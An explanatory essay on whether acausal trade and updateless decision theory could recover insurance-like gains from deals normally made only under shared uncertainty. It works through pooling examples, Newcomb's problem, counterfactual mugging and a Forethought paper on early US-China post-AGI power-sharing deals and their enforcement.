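# Can acausal trade recover the gains from deals made behind a veil of ignorance?

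## Deals that depend on not knowing who will win, and trade without contact

A homeowner and an insurer can both want an insurance deal only before they know whether the house will burn down. Suppose a house worth $200,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down this year, so that the average loss is $200. The owner is willing to pay $250 to hand the risk to an insurer, because losing the house would ruin her. The insurer holds thousands of such policies and expects to keep about $50 from each. Once the house has burned down, nobody will sell her a policy, because the seller would be certain to owe her $200,000. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought about agreements made before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), uses the same example and treats such deals as trades between possible states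 of the world. The owner gives up a little in the state where the house stands in exchange for a lot in the state where it burns, which she can do only while both states are still possible.

A gain is *ex ante* if a party expects it before the uncertainty resolves, and *ex post* if she still has it once she knows the outcome. An owner whose house is still standing at the end of the year is $250 poorer ex post, but she has made no mistake. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* distinguishes this ordinary hindsight from a more serious regret, where someone later realises that her reasoning was poor even given what she knew when she signed.

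The case is harder when agents reach the second stage without having signed anything in the first. Decision theorists have described acausal trade, a way for agents to cooperate without a contract or any contact, but it is not obvious whether it could replace the missing policy.

### Pooling a risk

House insurance moves a risk from someone who minds it a lot to someone who minds it very little. People who dislike risk equally can also gain by sharing their risks. In a mutual insurance scheme, for example, all the members pay into a pot that compensates whoever suffers a loss.

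Suppose two parties, A and B, face two equally likely states of the world. In the first, A has 100 units of some resource and B has 25. In the second, the holdings are reversed. Each party's utility is the square root of the number of units she holds, so extra units matter less when she already has many. The first 25 units are worth as much to her as the next 75. If they agree beforehand to pool everything and split it equally, each gets 62.5 units in either state.

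| | First state | Second state | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no deal | 100 units (utility 10) | 25 units (utility 5) | 7.5 |
| B, no deal | 25 units (utility 5) | 100 units (utility 10) | 7.5 |
| Either party, equal pooling | 62.5 units (utility 7.91) | 62.5 units (utility 7.91) | 7.91 |

The pool creates no new resources. Each party holds 62.5 units on average with or without it, and if utility rose in a straight line with holdings the deal would be worth nothing to either of them. The whole gain comes from removing the swing. One way to size it is to ask what certain amount would be as good as the gamble. The answer is 56.25 units, whose square root is 7.5, so the pool is worth 6.25 units to each party. Equal division isn't the only arrangement that helps, either. Any promise by the luckier party to hand over more than nothing and less than 75 units raises both expected utilities,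 with the peak at 37.5. (At 75 the two have merely changed places.)

Now suppose the first state occurs with no deal in place. A has 100 units, and B asks her to pool. If A agrees, she hands over 37.5 units and her utility drops from 10 to 7.91, while B's rises from 5 to 7.91. B gains more than A loses, about 2.91 against 2.09. But B cannot compensate A, because all B could offer is the same resource A would be giving away. If A cares only about her own holdings in the world she finds herself in, she refuses.

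### Bargains behind an imagined veil

Moral philosophers have used ignorance of this kind as a test of fairness. The phrase "veil of ignorance" comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), though the economist John Harsanyi had used the same idea in the 1950s. Behind the veil, the parties to a deal do not know which position each will occupy. Both men asked what a self-interested person would choose if she might turn out to be anybody.

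Harsanyi's chooser assumes that she is equally likely to land in each position and maximises her expected utility. With *n* people, she multiplies each person's utility by 1/*n* and adds the results, which gives the group's average utility. Her selfish calculation therefore ranks the options the same way as an impartial concern for everyone. If the chances are unequal, the result is a weighted sum, with the chances as weights. For A and B, a chooser with an even chance of being the rich party or the poor one compares 7.5 with 7.91, as in the table.

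Rawls wanted a thicker veil than Harsanyi's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Harsanyi's chooser knows everyone's desires and circumstances but not which person she is, whereas Rawls's parties also do not know their own values, the odds, or the history and wealth of their society. Rawls argued that they should follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad, because the choice settles the basic terms of their society for good, his principles guarantee a minimum they could live with, and the alternatives might leave them with something they could not live with. He likened this to the ordinary prudence of buying health or home insurance. Harsanyi thought maximin irrational, and an example that Rawls himself discussed shows why. Offered one lottery that pays either 0 or 100 and another that pays either 0.01 or 1, a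 follower of maximin takes the second. Rawls replied that the rule is only for exceptional choices.

Much of the debate since then has been about whether Rawls can stop his parties from using probabilities. *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* points out that if the parties may assign themselves an equal chance of being anyone, their expected utility is highest when they agree to maximise average utility.

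For A and B, both rules favour pooling. It raises the average utility, and it lifts the smallest holding from 25 to 62.5. The rules come apart if transfers are wasteful. Suppose half of whatever the richer party gives is lost on the way. Equalising would then leave each party with 50 units and a utility of 7.07, which is worse in expectation than no deal, and Harsanyi's chooser would in fact want no transfer at all, because the last unit is worth exactly twice as much to the poorer party as to the richer one. Maximin still calls for the full transfer, since 50 is more than 25. (Rawls reserved the rule for the principles of a whole society, so this illustrates how maximin works and is not a verdict he would have given on two gamblers.)

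An impartial bargain is a set of terms that each party would accept before knowing which position she would occupy. The terms depend on how much the parties know and how they treat risk. A and B are an easy case because their situations mirror each other.

The imagined veil does not give A a motive to give up any of her 100 units. Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls that a hypothetical agreement cannot bind anybody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls largely accepted this. The thought experiment is supposed to clarify convictions about justice that people already hold, and it creates no new obligations. If A is moved by fairness, that may be enough. If she wants only to do well by her own standards, she seems to have no reason to give up any units just because she would have signed an agreement that nobody offered her.

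### Cooperating without contact

A different sort of reason comes from decision theory. The usual starting point is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who cannot communicate each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $100 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $150 and the cooperator gets nothing.

A player who considers only what her choice will cause will defect. Defecting pays her $150 rather than $100 if the other player cooperates, and $1 rather than nothing if the other player defects. The other player reasons the same way, so they collect $1 each.

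But suppose the other player is an exact copy of her, facing the same problem with the same information. The copy will reason as she does and make the same choice, which means they will get $100 each if they cooperate or $1 each if they defect. So she does better by cooperating. Douglas Hofstadter, who popularised this argument in the 1980s, called it superrationality. Critics have compared it to magical thinking, as if a player could make her opponent cooperate by wishing. Hofstadter answered that neither player influences the other. Two competent people doing the same sum get the same result, and each can work out the other's result by doing the sum herself. A superrational player still defects against an opponent who will defect whatever she does.

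Newcomb's problem isolates the disagreement. William Newcomb, a physicist, devised it, and Robert Nozick published the first philosophical analysis in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before you choose, a predictor with an excellent record put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected you to take both.

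*Causal decision theory* is the view that one should choose the act with the best effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. The contents of the opaque box are already fixed, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever they are, so a causal decision theorist takes both. *Evidential decision theory* is the view that one should choose the act with the highest expected value given that one performs it. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, someone who takes only the opaque box can expect $990,000 and someone who takes both can expect $11,000, so an evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39 percent favoured taking both boxes and 31 percent favoured taking one.

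The dilemma against a copy has the same structure, with the copy's choice in place of the opaque box. Acausal trade is closely related. Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, describes it as two agents reaching a deal although they cannot interact causally. Each agent does what the other values because prediction or similarity links their choices. For example, two agents might be in regions of the universe too far apart to exchange signals. Each can make something that the other values at 3, but making it leaves the maker 1 worse off by its own standards. If both do so, each is 2 better off than if neither does. An agent that gives and gets nothing back loses 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with no court, reputation or chance of revenge to make either side cooperate.

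In trade of this kind, each agent has to infer that something like the other exists, what the other wants, and that what the other gives depends in some way on what it decides itself. Each must also care about things it will never see, as people often do when they worry about strangers abroad or wish that some past cruelty had not happened. The obvious way to cheat is to back out after the other side has committed itself, but this fails against a good predictor, which would predict the plan to back out.

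*Counterfactual trade* (owencb, 2015), a short post on the forum LessWrong that owencb calls speculative, draws the closest link between this kind of trade and the veil of ignorance. Suppose A can help B, and can readily imagine a scenario in which near-duplicates of the two have swapped places, so that B's counterpart can help A's. If B's counterpart can just as readily imagine A's scenario, the two helpers can trade, with A helping B here and B's counterpart helping A's counterpart there. Such trades would lead roughly to the rule of treating others as you would like them to treat you, although owencb doesn't claim that the rule originated this way.

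This resembles choosing behind a veil, except that a trader gives weight to others only to the extent that they would trade too, and gives more weight to those with more power to affect the world. Someone behind Harsanyi's veil gives everyone equal weight, including those who are powerless or won't cooperate.

Readers of the post questioned what "counterfactual" meant. One asked how a slaveholder in the early nineteenth century could imagine his position reversed, since the institutions that made him an owner could hardly have reversed it without making both people utterly different. owencb agreed that the scenario was underspecified and guessed that harder-to-imagine reversals would support less trade. Another reader could not see how anyone trades with someone she has only imagined. The reply was that the partners might be real people elsewhere in a large multiverse, or that acting as though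 one were trading with imagined partners could be a workable rule of thumb for dealing with real people who do the same. The first answer makes this ordinary acausal trade between agents who exist. The second gives A a reason to help only if real people will return the favour. Neither explains why A should help when the reversed scenario exists nowhere.

### The counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) presents a thought experiment about that last case. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict what you would do in any situation, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, and Omega now asks you for $100. Omega would have given you $10,000 on heads, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. You will never meet Omega again, and your decision will change nothing else in the world.

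Before the toss, someone who would pay has an expected gain of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), while someone who would refuse has an expected gain of zero. With some warning, you could have committed yourself to paying, for instance by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you ever turned Omega down. But you first heard of the arrangement after the toss. Nesov also stipulates that the coin comes up tails in practically all parallel worlds, to rule out the idea that the money might reach another version of you in one of them.

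In Newcomb's problem you choose without knowing what is in the opaque box, whereas here you already know that you lost the coin toss. Knowing this is enough to change evidential decision theory's answer. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theorists both refuse to pay. The evidential decision theorist refuses because, once she knows the coin landed tails, her paying is no longer evidence that she will receive any money. An *updateless* agent pays, because it follows the policy that looked best before it learned its own situation.

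Commenters on the post disagreed about whether this is a virtue. One argued that if you want to be the sort of person who pays when asked, you should pay when asked. Another answered that the coin had already landed and there was no longer any chance of getting the $10,000. A third imagined No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. The best policy then depends on which being you expect to meet. With Nesov's stakes, paying is the better policy in advance if the chance of meeting No-mega rather than Omega is below about 33 percent. This is a good reason not to treat a willingness to pay as good in itself, but it doesn't resolve the original puzzle, because in Nesov's story you have already met Omega.

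A and B can be put in the same position without a contract. Suppose each can predict the other well, and each would hand over 37.5 units when rich if and only if she predicts that the other would have done so in her place. Before the state of the world is known, A's expected utility is 7.91 if she has this disposition, the same as with a contract, and 7.5 if she would refuse. But if A turns out to be the one with 100 units, the state in which B would have repaid her did not happen, and paying lowers her utility from 10 to 7.91.

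The question is whether agents whose choices are linked like this can still reach the outcome that an early deal would have given them, once one of them knows that she has won. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* takes the view that such deals are possible only while the parties share uncertainty, so they must make them early or never. A reader replying to the paper's announcement, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, proposed instead that some agents need no specific deal in advance, and can do their thinking later and then compensate whoever suffered the loss. The third view is that this may work for risks an agent could once have insured against, but not for every risk, because nobody exists early enough to insure against never being born or being born with different values.

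## The view that these deals must be made early or never

The claim that insurance must be arranged before the outcome is known rests on a standard result in economics. The simplest example has two people, one good and two possible states of the world whose odds both people know. The two trade away their risk if a market opens before anyone learns the state, but do not trade at all if it opens afterwards. Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, gives this example and credits Drèze with first noticing that information can have a negative value, though economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. A and B, with their 100 and 25 units, form such an economy.

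People sometimes act on the same logic. Hatchondo cites a survey of relatives of people with a hereditary form of breast and ovarian cancer, in which 57 percent turned down a free genetic test. One reason they gave was the risk of losing their health insurance. A result could have helped them plan, but it could also have removed the uncertainty that made them insurable.

News is not always harmful. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that learning the state of the world in advance has no value to a community of identical people who can only exchange what they already hold, but has value if they can change what they produce. Gottardi and Rahi (2012), in *Value of Information in Competitive Economies with Incomplete Markets*, found that where people lack contracts to cover every risk, a change in public information can leave everyone better off or everyone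 worse off. People who insure before the news arrives avoid the harm.

In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, Fin Moorhouse applies this reasoning to an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up their own development and much else. He argues that delaying lasting commitments until society has learned more and had time to reflect, as many people recommend, means losing the deals that depend on uncertainty. He describes three kinds: deals over each party's share of resources, the size of the total, and which moral or theoretical claims prove true. None requires the parties to disagree about the odds.

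### Two powers and one prize

In Moorhouse's main example, the US and China each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take nearly all future resources. The winner ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. He assumes that each side cares about the order of magnitude of its holdings, so its utility is the base-10 logarithm of its units. Winning is then worth 4 and losing 0.

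If the US wins with probability *p*, its expected utility is 4*p* and China's is 4(1 − *p*). The US would value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 10^(4*p*) units, and China would value it the same as a guaranteed 10^(4(1 − *p*)) units. At even odds, both amounts are 100 units. Each side would then trade its half chance of 10,000 units for any guarantee above 100, and an equal split would give it 5,000.

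The surplus from a deal is whatever remains of the 10,000 units once each side has the amount that makes it indifferent:

S(*p*) = 10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*))

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

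Both sides prefer some deal to the race unless one is certain to win, but the terms increasingly favor one side as its chance of winning grows. Both will accept an equal split only while the chance of an American win is between about 8 and 92 percent.

The size of these numbers depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic utility. With the square-root utility from the pooling example, the even gamble is worth about 2,550 units to each side, and the surplus falls to about 4,900. As in that example, the surplus would vanish if utility rose in a straight line. Moorhouse's assumption roughly fits a government that mainly fears ending up with nothing, but not one that wants resources for a project that gets steadily better with size.

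A deal can also fail because both sides are too confident of winning. If each believes it has a 95 percent chance, each holds out for 6,310 of the 10,000 units, so no deal is possible. In this model, a deal between equally confident rivals fails once each puts its own chances above about 92 percent.

### Why the surplus shrinks

Moorhouse argues that the expected surplus can only fall as time passes, whatever the odds are at the start. He assumes that both sides share one estimate of *p* and revise it rationally. That makes *p* a martingale, meaning that today's estimate equals the average of the estimates that might replace it tomorrow. If both sides expected tomorrow's news to raise the figure, they would have raised it already. The surplus is also a strictly concave function of *p*, so its curve bends downward everywhere, and a step towards even odds adds less than an equal step away takes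 off. Put together, these give

E[S(*p* tomorrow)] ≤ S(*p* today).

For example, suppose the US has a 90 percent chance of winning, and a test next month will move that to 95 or 85 percent with equal probability. The surplus is 6,016 today. After the test it will be 3,688 if the US's chance rises and about 7,484 if it falls. The average of these is roughly 5,586, which is less than today's surplus. Once one side has won, the surplus is zero.

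Moorhouse finds that if the parties always divide the surplus in the same proportions, delay helps the side that is ahead and hurts the side that is behind. Suppose they always divide it equally. A deal today gives the US 6,989 units and China 3,011. If they wait for the test and then sign, the US gets either 8,154 or 6,254, a gamble it values as much as a guaranteed 7,141. China gets either 1,846 or 3,746, which it values as much as a guaranteed 2,630. So the US would rather wait. But China can persuade it to sign now by offering a split of 7,200 to 2,800, which is better for both than waiting. Moorhouse therefore concludes that both sides should prefer to sign early.

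The same figures suggest that a short delay does fairly little harm. If the two sides wait for one test and then sign, they lose the equivalent of about 230 units out of 10,000. They lose much more if the race finishes without a deal. The shrinking surplus is therefore a weak reason to hurry if a few more months would produce better terms or a better way to enforce them.

Moorhouse also wants this deal for a reason that doesn't depend on either power's interests. If two powers shared the world, power would be less concentrated than if one of them owned it. People could still compare different systems, and those with different values could trade. He thinks this should appeal to anyone who is unsure which values are right.

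### Betting on the size of the total

In the second kind of deal, the parties' shares are settled, but it is uncertain how much there will be to share. Farmers make deals like this when they sell wheat in advance at a fixed price to speculators, who mind the risk less. Moorhouse's version concerns resources such as sunlight or other stars, which governments might or might not auction to private owners.

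Suppose Annie and Bob will have 100 units each if the total is big and 10 each if it is small, with equal odds. Annie is indifferent to risk, so she values her position at the average, 55 units. Bob's utility is logarithmic, so he values his at 31.6. They agree that Bob will give Annie 30 units if the total is big and that Annie will give Bob 8 if it is small.

| | Big total | Small total | Equivalent guaranteed amount |
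|---|---|---|---|
| Annie, no deal | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Bob, no deal | 100 | 10 | 31.6 |
| Annie, with the deal | 130 | 2 | 66 |
| Bob, with the deal | 70 | 18 | 35.5 |

Bob's average holding drops from 55 units to 44, but he is still better off by his own standards because his worst case improves from 10 units to 18. Annie gains the 11 units he gives up on average.

Such deals can arise from differences in values as well as in risk aversion. Clara may care more than David about having resources in worlds where those resources can relieve a great deal of wild animal suffering. David can promise to pay her if they turn out to be in such a world, and she can promise to pay him if they don't.

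### Betting on which moral view is true

The third kind of deal depends on an answer that nobody has worked out yet. For example, two mathematicians whose research relies on opposite answers to an open conjecture could agree that whoever turns out to be right will pay the other. Moorhouse is more interested in moral questions, and his example uses a totalist axiology, roughly the view that an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains.

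Ava and Ben think there is a 10 percent chance that totalism is true. Ava believes a unit of resources does 100 times as much good if totalism is true as it does if totalism is false, while Ben values a unit equally either way. Each will have 50 units in both cases, which gives Ava an expected value of 545 and Ben one of 50. Ben agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if totalism is true, and Ava agrees to give Ben 6 of hers if it is false. Ben would break even at about 5.6 units. Ava now has 100 units if totalism is true and 44 if it is false. Her expected value rises to 1,039.6 and Ben's to 50.4.

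Ava's gain stops at roughly double because she has bought everything Ben had to sell. In a large market where few people share her view, she could go further and sell all her holdings in the likelier case. If *q* is the probability of the case she cares about and *m* is how much more she values resources in it, her expected value increases by a factor of

*m* / (*qm* + 1 − *q*).

When *q* is 0.1 and *m* is 100, the factor is about 9.2. It never exceeds 1/*q*, which here is 10, however large *m* becomes. A unit in a state with a one-in-ten chance trades for about a tenth of a guaranteed unit, so Ava can get at most ten times her holding. Even if she thought resources were 10^100 times as valuable under totalism, trading would multiply her expected impact by at most ten.

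This limit matters because the moral stakes in arguments about the far future are often enormous, and people could easily assume that the gains from trade are enormous too. Moorhouse notes that the cap doesn't apply to moral public goods, which many people value somewhat on moral grounds but which each person, acting alone, would pass over in favour of something for herself. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that everyone can be better off if they all agree to fund such goods together.

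Ava and Ben also need a judge, because moral debates rarely end in a verdict both sides accept. Moorhouse suggests they appoint a future AI model from a developer they both roughly trust. They would agree on the wording of the question and the date in advance, test the model for fairness and rigour, and cancel the deal if it reached no conclusion. He grants that they would have to negotiate over the model and the wording. That negotiation could be hard, since anyone who can guess how a model will answer already knows who is likely to win.

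### Holding the winner to the deal

A reader of the newsletter version of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that powerful parties have often broken deals they made earlier. The danger is greatest between great powers, because no court can enforce their deals and a country about to take nearly everything has little to fear from sanctions or a bad reputation. Without enforcement, a winner who has signed a deal has no selfish reason to keep it, and so is in almost the same position as A with her 100 units and no contract.

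Moorhouse's first suggestion is that the two powers grow in step and punish small violations as they occur, so that neither reaches a point where one betrayal would decide everything. This requires each side to see what the other is doing, to be patient, and to lack any single move that would win outright. The SALT and START treaties on nuclear weapons took a similar approach, using satellites and inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that both sides stayed vulnerable. But a country might be able to build the decisive technology in secret.

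AI could also make promises more binding. Each side could hand control of retaliation to systems that would retaliate even when doing so no longer served that side's interests, or install systems that would damage its own side if it broke the deal. The other side would still have to verify that these systems work as described. More ambitiously, the two powers could build a joint military force run by AI systems they designed together and bound to the deal's terms. They could also merge some of their functions, as members of the European Union did with trade policy and currency, until separating would hurt both.

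A temporary deal requires less trust than a permanent one. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would turn out to be. But if one side is much stronger when the deal expires, the new terms will reflect its strength, and much of the original insurance will be lost. Both sides might even compete to strengthen their bargaining positions as the date approaches.

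Moorhouse is fairly unsure whether any of this would work, though more hopeful than not. In a comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, OscarD proposed that the US and China instead build a single superintelligent system together, which would remove the need for a separate enforcer. Michael Dickens replied that if the two countries could cooperate that closely, they should agree not to build one until there was broad consensus on how to do it safely.

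The advice to sign early is in some tension with the need for enforcement. The surplus is largest at the start, when nobody has tested the mechanisms for holding the winner to her word. In Moorhouse's own model, a short delay reduces the surplus only slightly, so it may be better to build those mechanisms first, as long as neither side pulls decisively ahead in the meantime.

### Promising income that does not exist yet

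Private parties can ask a court to enforce a deal, but they may have nothing suitable to stake. This problem is manageable if governments auction the new resources, because people can place money in escrow today and the winner of the deal can use it to bid. People ridiculed a similar proposal to auction radio spectrum in the US, but the first such auction raised more than $600 million.

If a government instead gives every citizen an equal claim to the stars, today's wealth will be a small part of what people own, so any significant deal would have to pledge the windfall itself. American contract law gives such pledges limited support. US Legal's *Future Contractual Interests* explains that a man may sell the wool that will grow on his own sheep but not on someone else's. If someone tries to transfer a right she expects under a contract not yet made, the law treats this only as a promise to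 transfer the right later. Moorhouse concludes that common law courts would not recognise deals about windfalls that may never come, which would leave the parties to arrange their own enforcement. That may be slightly too pessimistic, because a promise to transfer, though weaker than a transfer, still has some force.

People might also be unable to own or sell the new resources. They could then trade only political influence over how society uses them. Moorhouse compares this to vote swapping, which is effectively legal in the US, and guesses that the law would allow such trades.

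### Signing too soon

Moorhouse mainly worries that people who make early deals will regret their reasoning as well as their luck. Someone might sell her claim to distant resources cheaply because she cannot imagine a use for them, then think of several when it is too late. If AI has made human labour nearly worthless by then, she will not be able to earn her wealth back.

His cautionary example is Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave each citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation and knowing little about shares, quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums. A few insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

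Moorhouse suggests several safeguards. Parties might have to pass a test showing they understand the deal. An agreed authority, perhaps a future AI model, could void a deal if one side had seriously misjudged it at the time. Society could cap the share of future resources that anyone may stake, for instance at 10 percent. It could also restrict certain uses of the winnings, such as building weapons.

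Voiding clauses need careful design because a loser has an incentive to present bad luck as bad judgement, and if the arbiter is too sympathetic, the deal no longer insures anybody. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, wondered whether a mechanism like this could fill in the terms of the whole deal later. With a cap, nobody needs to judge who was wise. It limits the damage from a foolish deal, but it also limits the gains from a good one.

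Moorhouse would start by allowing a small set of deals, with guardrails of this kind. He considers power-sharing deals between states the most valuable and the hardest to achieve. He thinks deals are relatively safe when people stake resources they already own.

### What the argument takes for granted

All of this assumes that a gain which depends on uncertainty is lost once the uncertainty ends. Gottardi and Rahi describe a 2004 result by Campbell that clarifies this assumption. Campbell compared the outcomes a group can reach with more and with less information, provided that nobody, once informed, does worse than she would by walking away. Under that condition, more information always hurts, in the sense that for any outcome the better-informed group can reach, the less-informed group can reach one that everybody would have preferred beforehand.

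Campbell's condition restricts what people will accept but doesn't change how much they have to share. After A learns that she is the rich one, she still has the 37.5 units that would have insured B. On LessWrong, a reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* quoted Moorhouse's premise that "some deals require uncertainty" and answered, "Skill issue?", but added that there was no guarantee all agents would have the skill by the first time it was crucial. An updateless agent, which pays Omega even after losing the coin toss, deliberately breaks Campbell's condition.

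## The view that the insurance can be paid afterwards without a prior deal

The reader who answered Moorhouse with "Skill issue?" thought that some agents could insure each other retroactively, by working out who had lost and collecting a little from everyone else to compensate them. The reader expected this to work mainly through acausal reasoning, or possibly because the agents had made a more general deal earlier.

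A general deal of this sort would resemble Cotton-Barratt's suggestion, in the comments on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, of leaving the terms to wiser successors. But this deal is still made early, and someone has to hold the winner to it. The bolder claim is that the insurance can be paid even by agents who never agreed to anything.

The reader preferred the reverse scheme to fixing the details of power-sharing now, but granted that this preference might depend on a controversial hunch that careful thinkers end up with similar attitudes. Early deals would be fine as long as they gave way to the reverse scheme if it worked. Even someone confident in the reverse scheme should support early deals that reduce conflict with agents who don't share that confidence.

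Suppose 1,000 people each own an uninsured $200,000 house, and one house burns down. If the other 999 owners each send its owner $200, she receives $199,800, and everybody ends the year $200 poorer. Anyone who disliked risk would have welcomed this arrangement in January, but by December 999 of the owners know that their houses are still standing. Even if one of them is certain that her neighbours think exactly as she does, and will pay if and only if she pays, she has no selfish reason to pay, because their payments go to somebody else. She would also need a reason to give weight to the case in which her own house burned down.

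### A's choice once she is rich

The same problem arises between two people in the pooling example. A has 100 units and B has 25. Call this A's branch, and call the alternative, in which B would have had 100 and A 25, B's branch. Each person's utility is the square root of her holdings. Assume for now that the two choices are perfectly linked, so that B gives A 37.5 units in B's branch if and only if A gives B 37.5 in A's branch. Giving lowers A's utility in A's branch from 10 to 7.91, a loss of about 2.09. B's gift raises A's utility in B's branch from 5 to 7.91, a gain of about 2.91.

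| What A adds up | If she keeps everything | If she gives 37.5 units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her utility in her own branch | 10 | 7.91 | −2.09 |
| Her utility in both branches, if both are real | 15 | 15.81 | +0.81 |
| Her expected utility before she knew the state | 7.5 | 7.91 | +0.41 |

The bottom row is half the middle row, so the two sums always lead to the same choice here, but A's reason for giving weight to B's branch differs between them. In the middle row, she cares about a counterpart who exists there and is poor. In the bottom row, she once thought B's branch as likely as her own and still uses those odds, although she now knows how things turned out.

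Concern for a counterpart comes in degrees. Let *w* be the weight that A gives to her counterpart's utility, where 1 means as much weight as she gives her own, and suppose B reasons in the same way. The transfer *t* that A would most like both of them to make is the one that maximises

√(100 − *t*) + *w*√(25 + *t*).

The solution is *t* = (100*w*² − 25)/(1 + *w*²). If *w* is 1, A gives the full 37.5 units. If *w* is 0.8, she gives about 23.8, and if it is 0.5 or less, she gives nothing. For an updateless A, *w* equals the original odds, which were even, so she gives 37.5.

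Each reason can also apply without the other. Suppose B's branch exists nowhere, as Nesov stipulated for the counterfactual mugging. A then has no poor counterpart to care about, but if she is updateless she gives anyway. Now suppose both branches exist and A knew from the start she would be the rich one. She never had a reason to insure against being poor, so an updateless A who cares only about her own holdings keeps everything, but an A who cares about her poor counterpart still gives.

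(A might also simply care about B, who gains 2.91 in A's own branch. But then she would give even if B would never have done the same for her, which is generosity and not insurance.)

### Following the policy that looked best beforehand

An updateless A chooses the policy she would have wanted while both states were still possible. She works out how B would have behaved under each policy open to her and compares the policies' expected utilities at the original odds. She then does what the best policy prescribes for someone with 100 units.

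A still knows that she is rich. Oesterheld notes in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) that updateless agents usually respond to news just as other people do. Someone who bites into a foul apple will throw it away, and she would have planned beforehand to do so if it was foul. The earlier plan and the later preference conflict only in rare cases, such as the counterfactual mugging and A's situation.

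The main argument for reasoning this way is that anyone who would have committed to paying Omega before the coin landed would also want to commit in every similar case, including those she has not imagined. The simplest way to do so is to resolve always to do what she would have committed to. Even a causal decision theorist would resolve this for cases where the other side bases its prediction on what she is like after she resolves, because her resolution then causes the prediction.

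This argument is strongest for an A who became updateless while she was still uncertain. It is weaker for an A who first hears of the idea when she already has the 100 units. Oesterheld mentions other arguments that would apply to her too, but considers them more complicated and not well established. So agents may be able to settle the terms of the insurance later but still need to become updateless while they are uncertain.

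Nor does being updateless make A generous. Suppose that she and B each have a settled disposition either to give 37.5 units when rich or to keep everything, and that nothing links the two dispositions. A's expected utility, before anyone knows the state, is then:

| | B would give | B would keep |
|---|---|---|
| A would give | 7.91 | 6.45 |
| A would keep | 8.95 | 7.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B's policy is, A does better with a policy of keeping everything. So if an updateless A knows that B would have kept everything, she keeps everything too. Being updateless gives her a reason to count B's branch, but to have a reason to give, she also needs B's giving to depend on her own.

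### Predicting each other

Prediction can link A's giving to B's. A works out what B would do in B's branch, B works out what A would do in A's, and each gives only if she expects the other to give. If they do this by simulating each other, they never finish, because A has to simulate B's simulation of A, which contains another simulation of B, and so on.

*acausal normalcy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that agents can avoid this regress by writing arguments or formal proofs about each other, which also takes much less computation. One tool it mentions is a result in logic called Payor's Lemma. Let *x* be the statement that both agents give, and let □*x* mean that *x* is provable. The lemma states that if □(□*x* → *x*) → *x* is provable, then *x* is provable too. To use it, both agents adopt the rule of giving if they can prove □*x* → *x*, which means proving that if mutual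 giving is provable, it will happen. The argument that they both give is short:

1. If *x* is true, then □*x* → *x* is also true, because anything implies a true statement.
2. So anyone with a proof of *x* could extend it into a proof of □*x* → *x*.
3. Under the agents' rule, a proof of □*x* → *x* leads both of them to give, which makes *x* true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together show that if *x* is provable, it is true. This is the proof that the rule requires, so both agents give.

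Each agent has to know that the other follows the rule, but neither has to simulate the other. This is easier to imagine for computer programs that can read each other's code than for people. A reader of owencb's post on counterfactual trade suggested that two AI systems might each verify that the other had modified itself to uphold a bargain, but doubted that a human could do this.

Counterfactual trade was partly meant to make prediction easier, since imagining a vivid scenario, such as swapping places with a neighbour, narrows the search for partners. owencb suggested that this could explain why people feel weaker obligations to those further away. It is harder to imagine swapping places with someone from a very different community, and harder to be confident that they are imagining the same swap.

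The swap need not be exact. owencb also told the reader who had asked about the slaveholder that the slaveholder could trade with a scenario in which the other person had some other kind of power over him.

This sort of trade requires A to care about her own counterpart in the imagined scenario, and B's counterpart to care about B. One commenter defended the version in which the scenario is only imagined, using the example of helping a friend because she would have done the same for you. You benefit when you are in trouble yourself, because the friend you turn to will probably resemble the one you imagined. This is a sensible reason to help friends, but it depends on the possibility of needing help later, so it gives A no reason to pay if she is going to stay rich.

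### Cooperating through similarity

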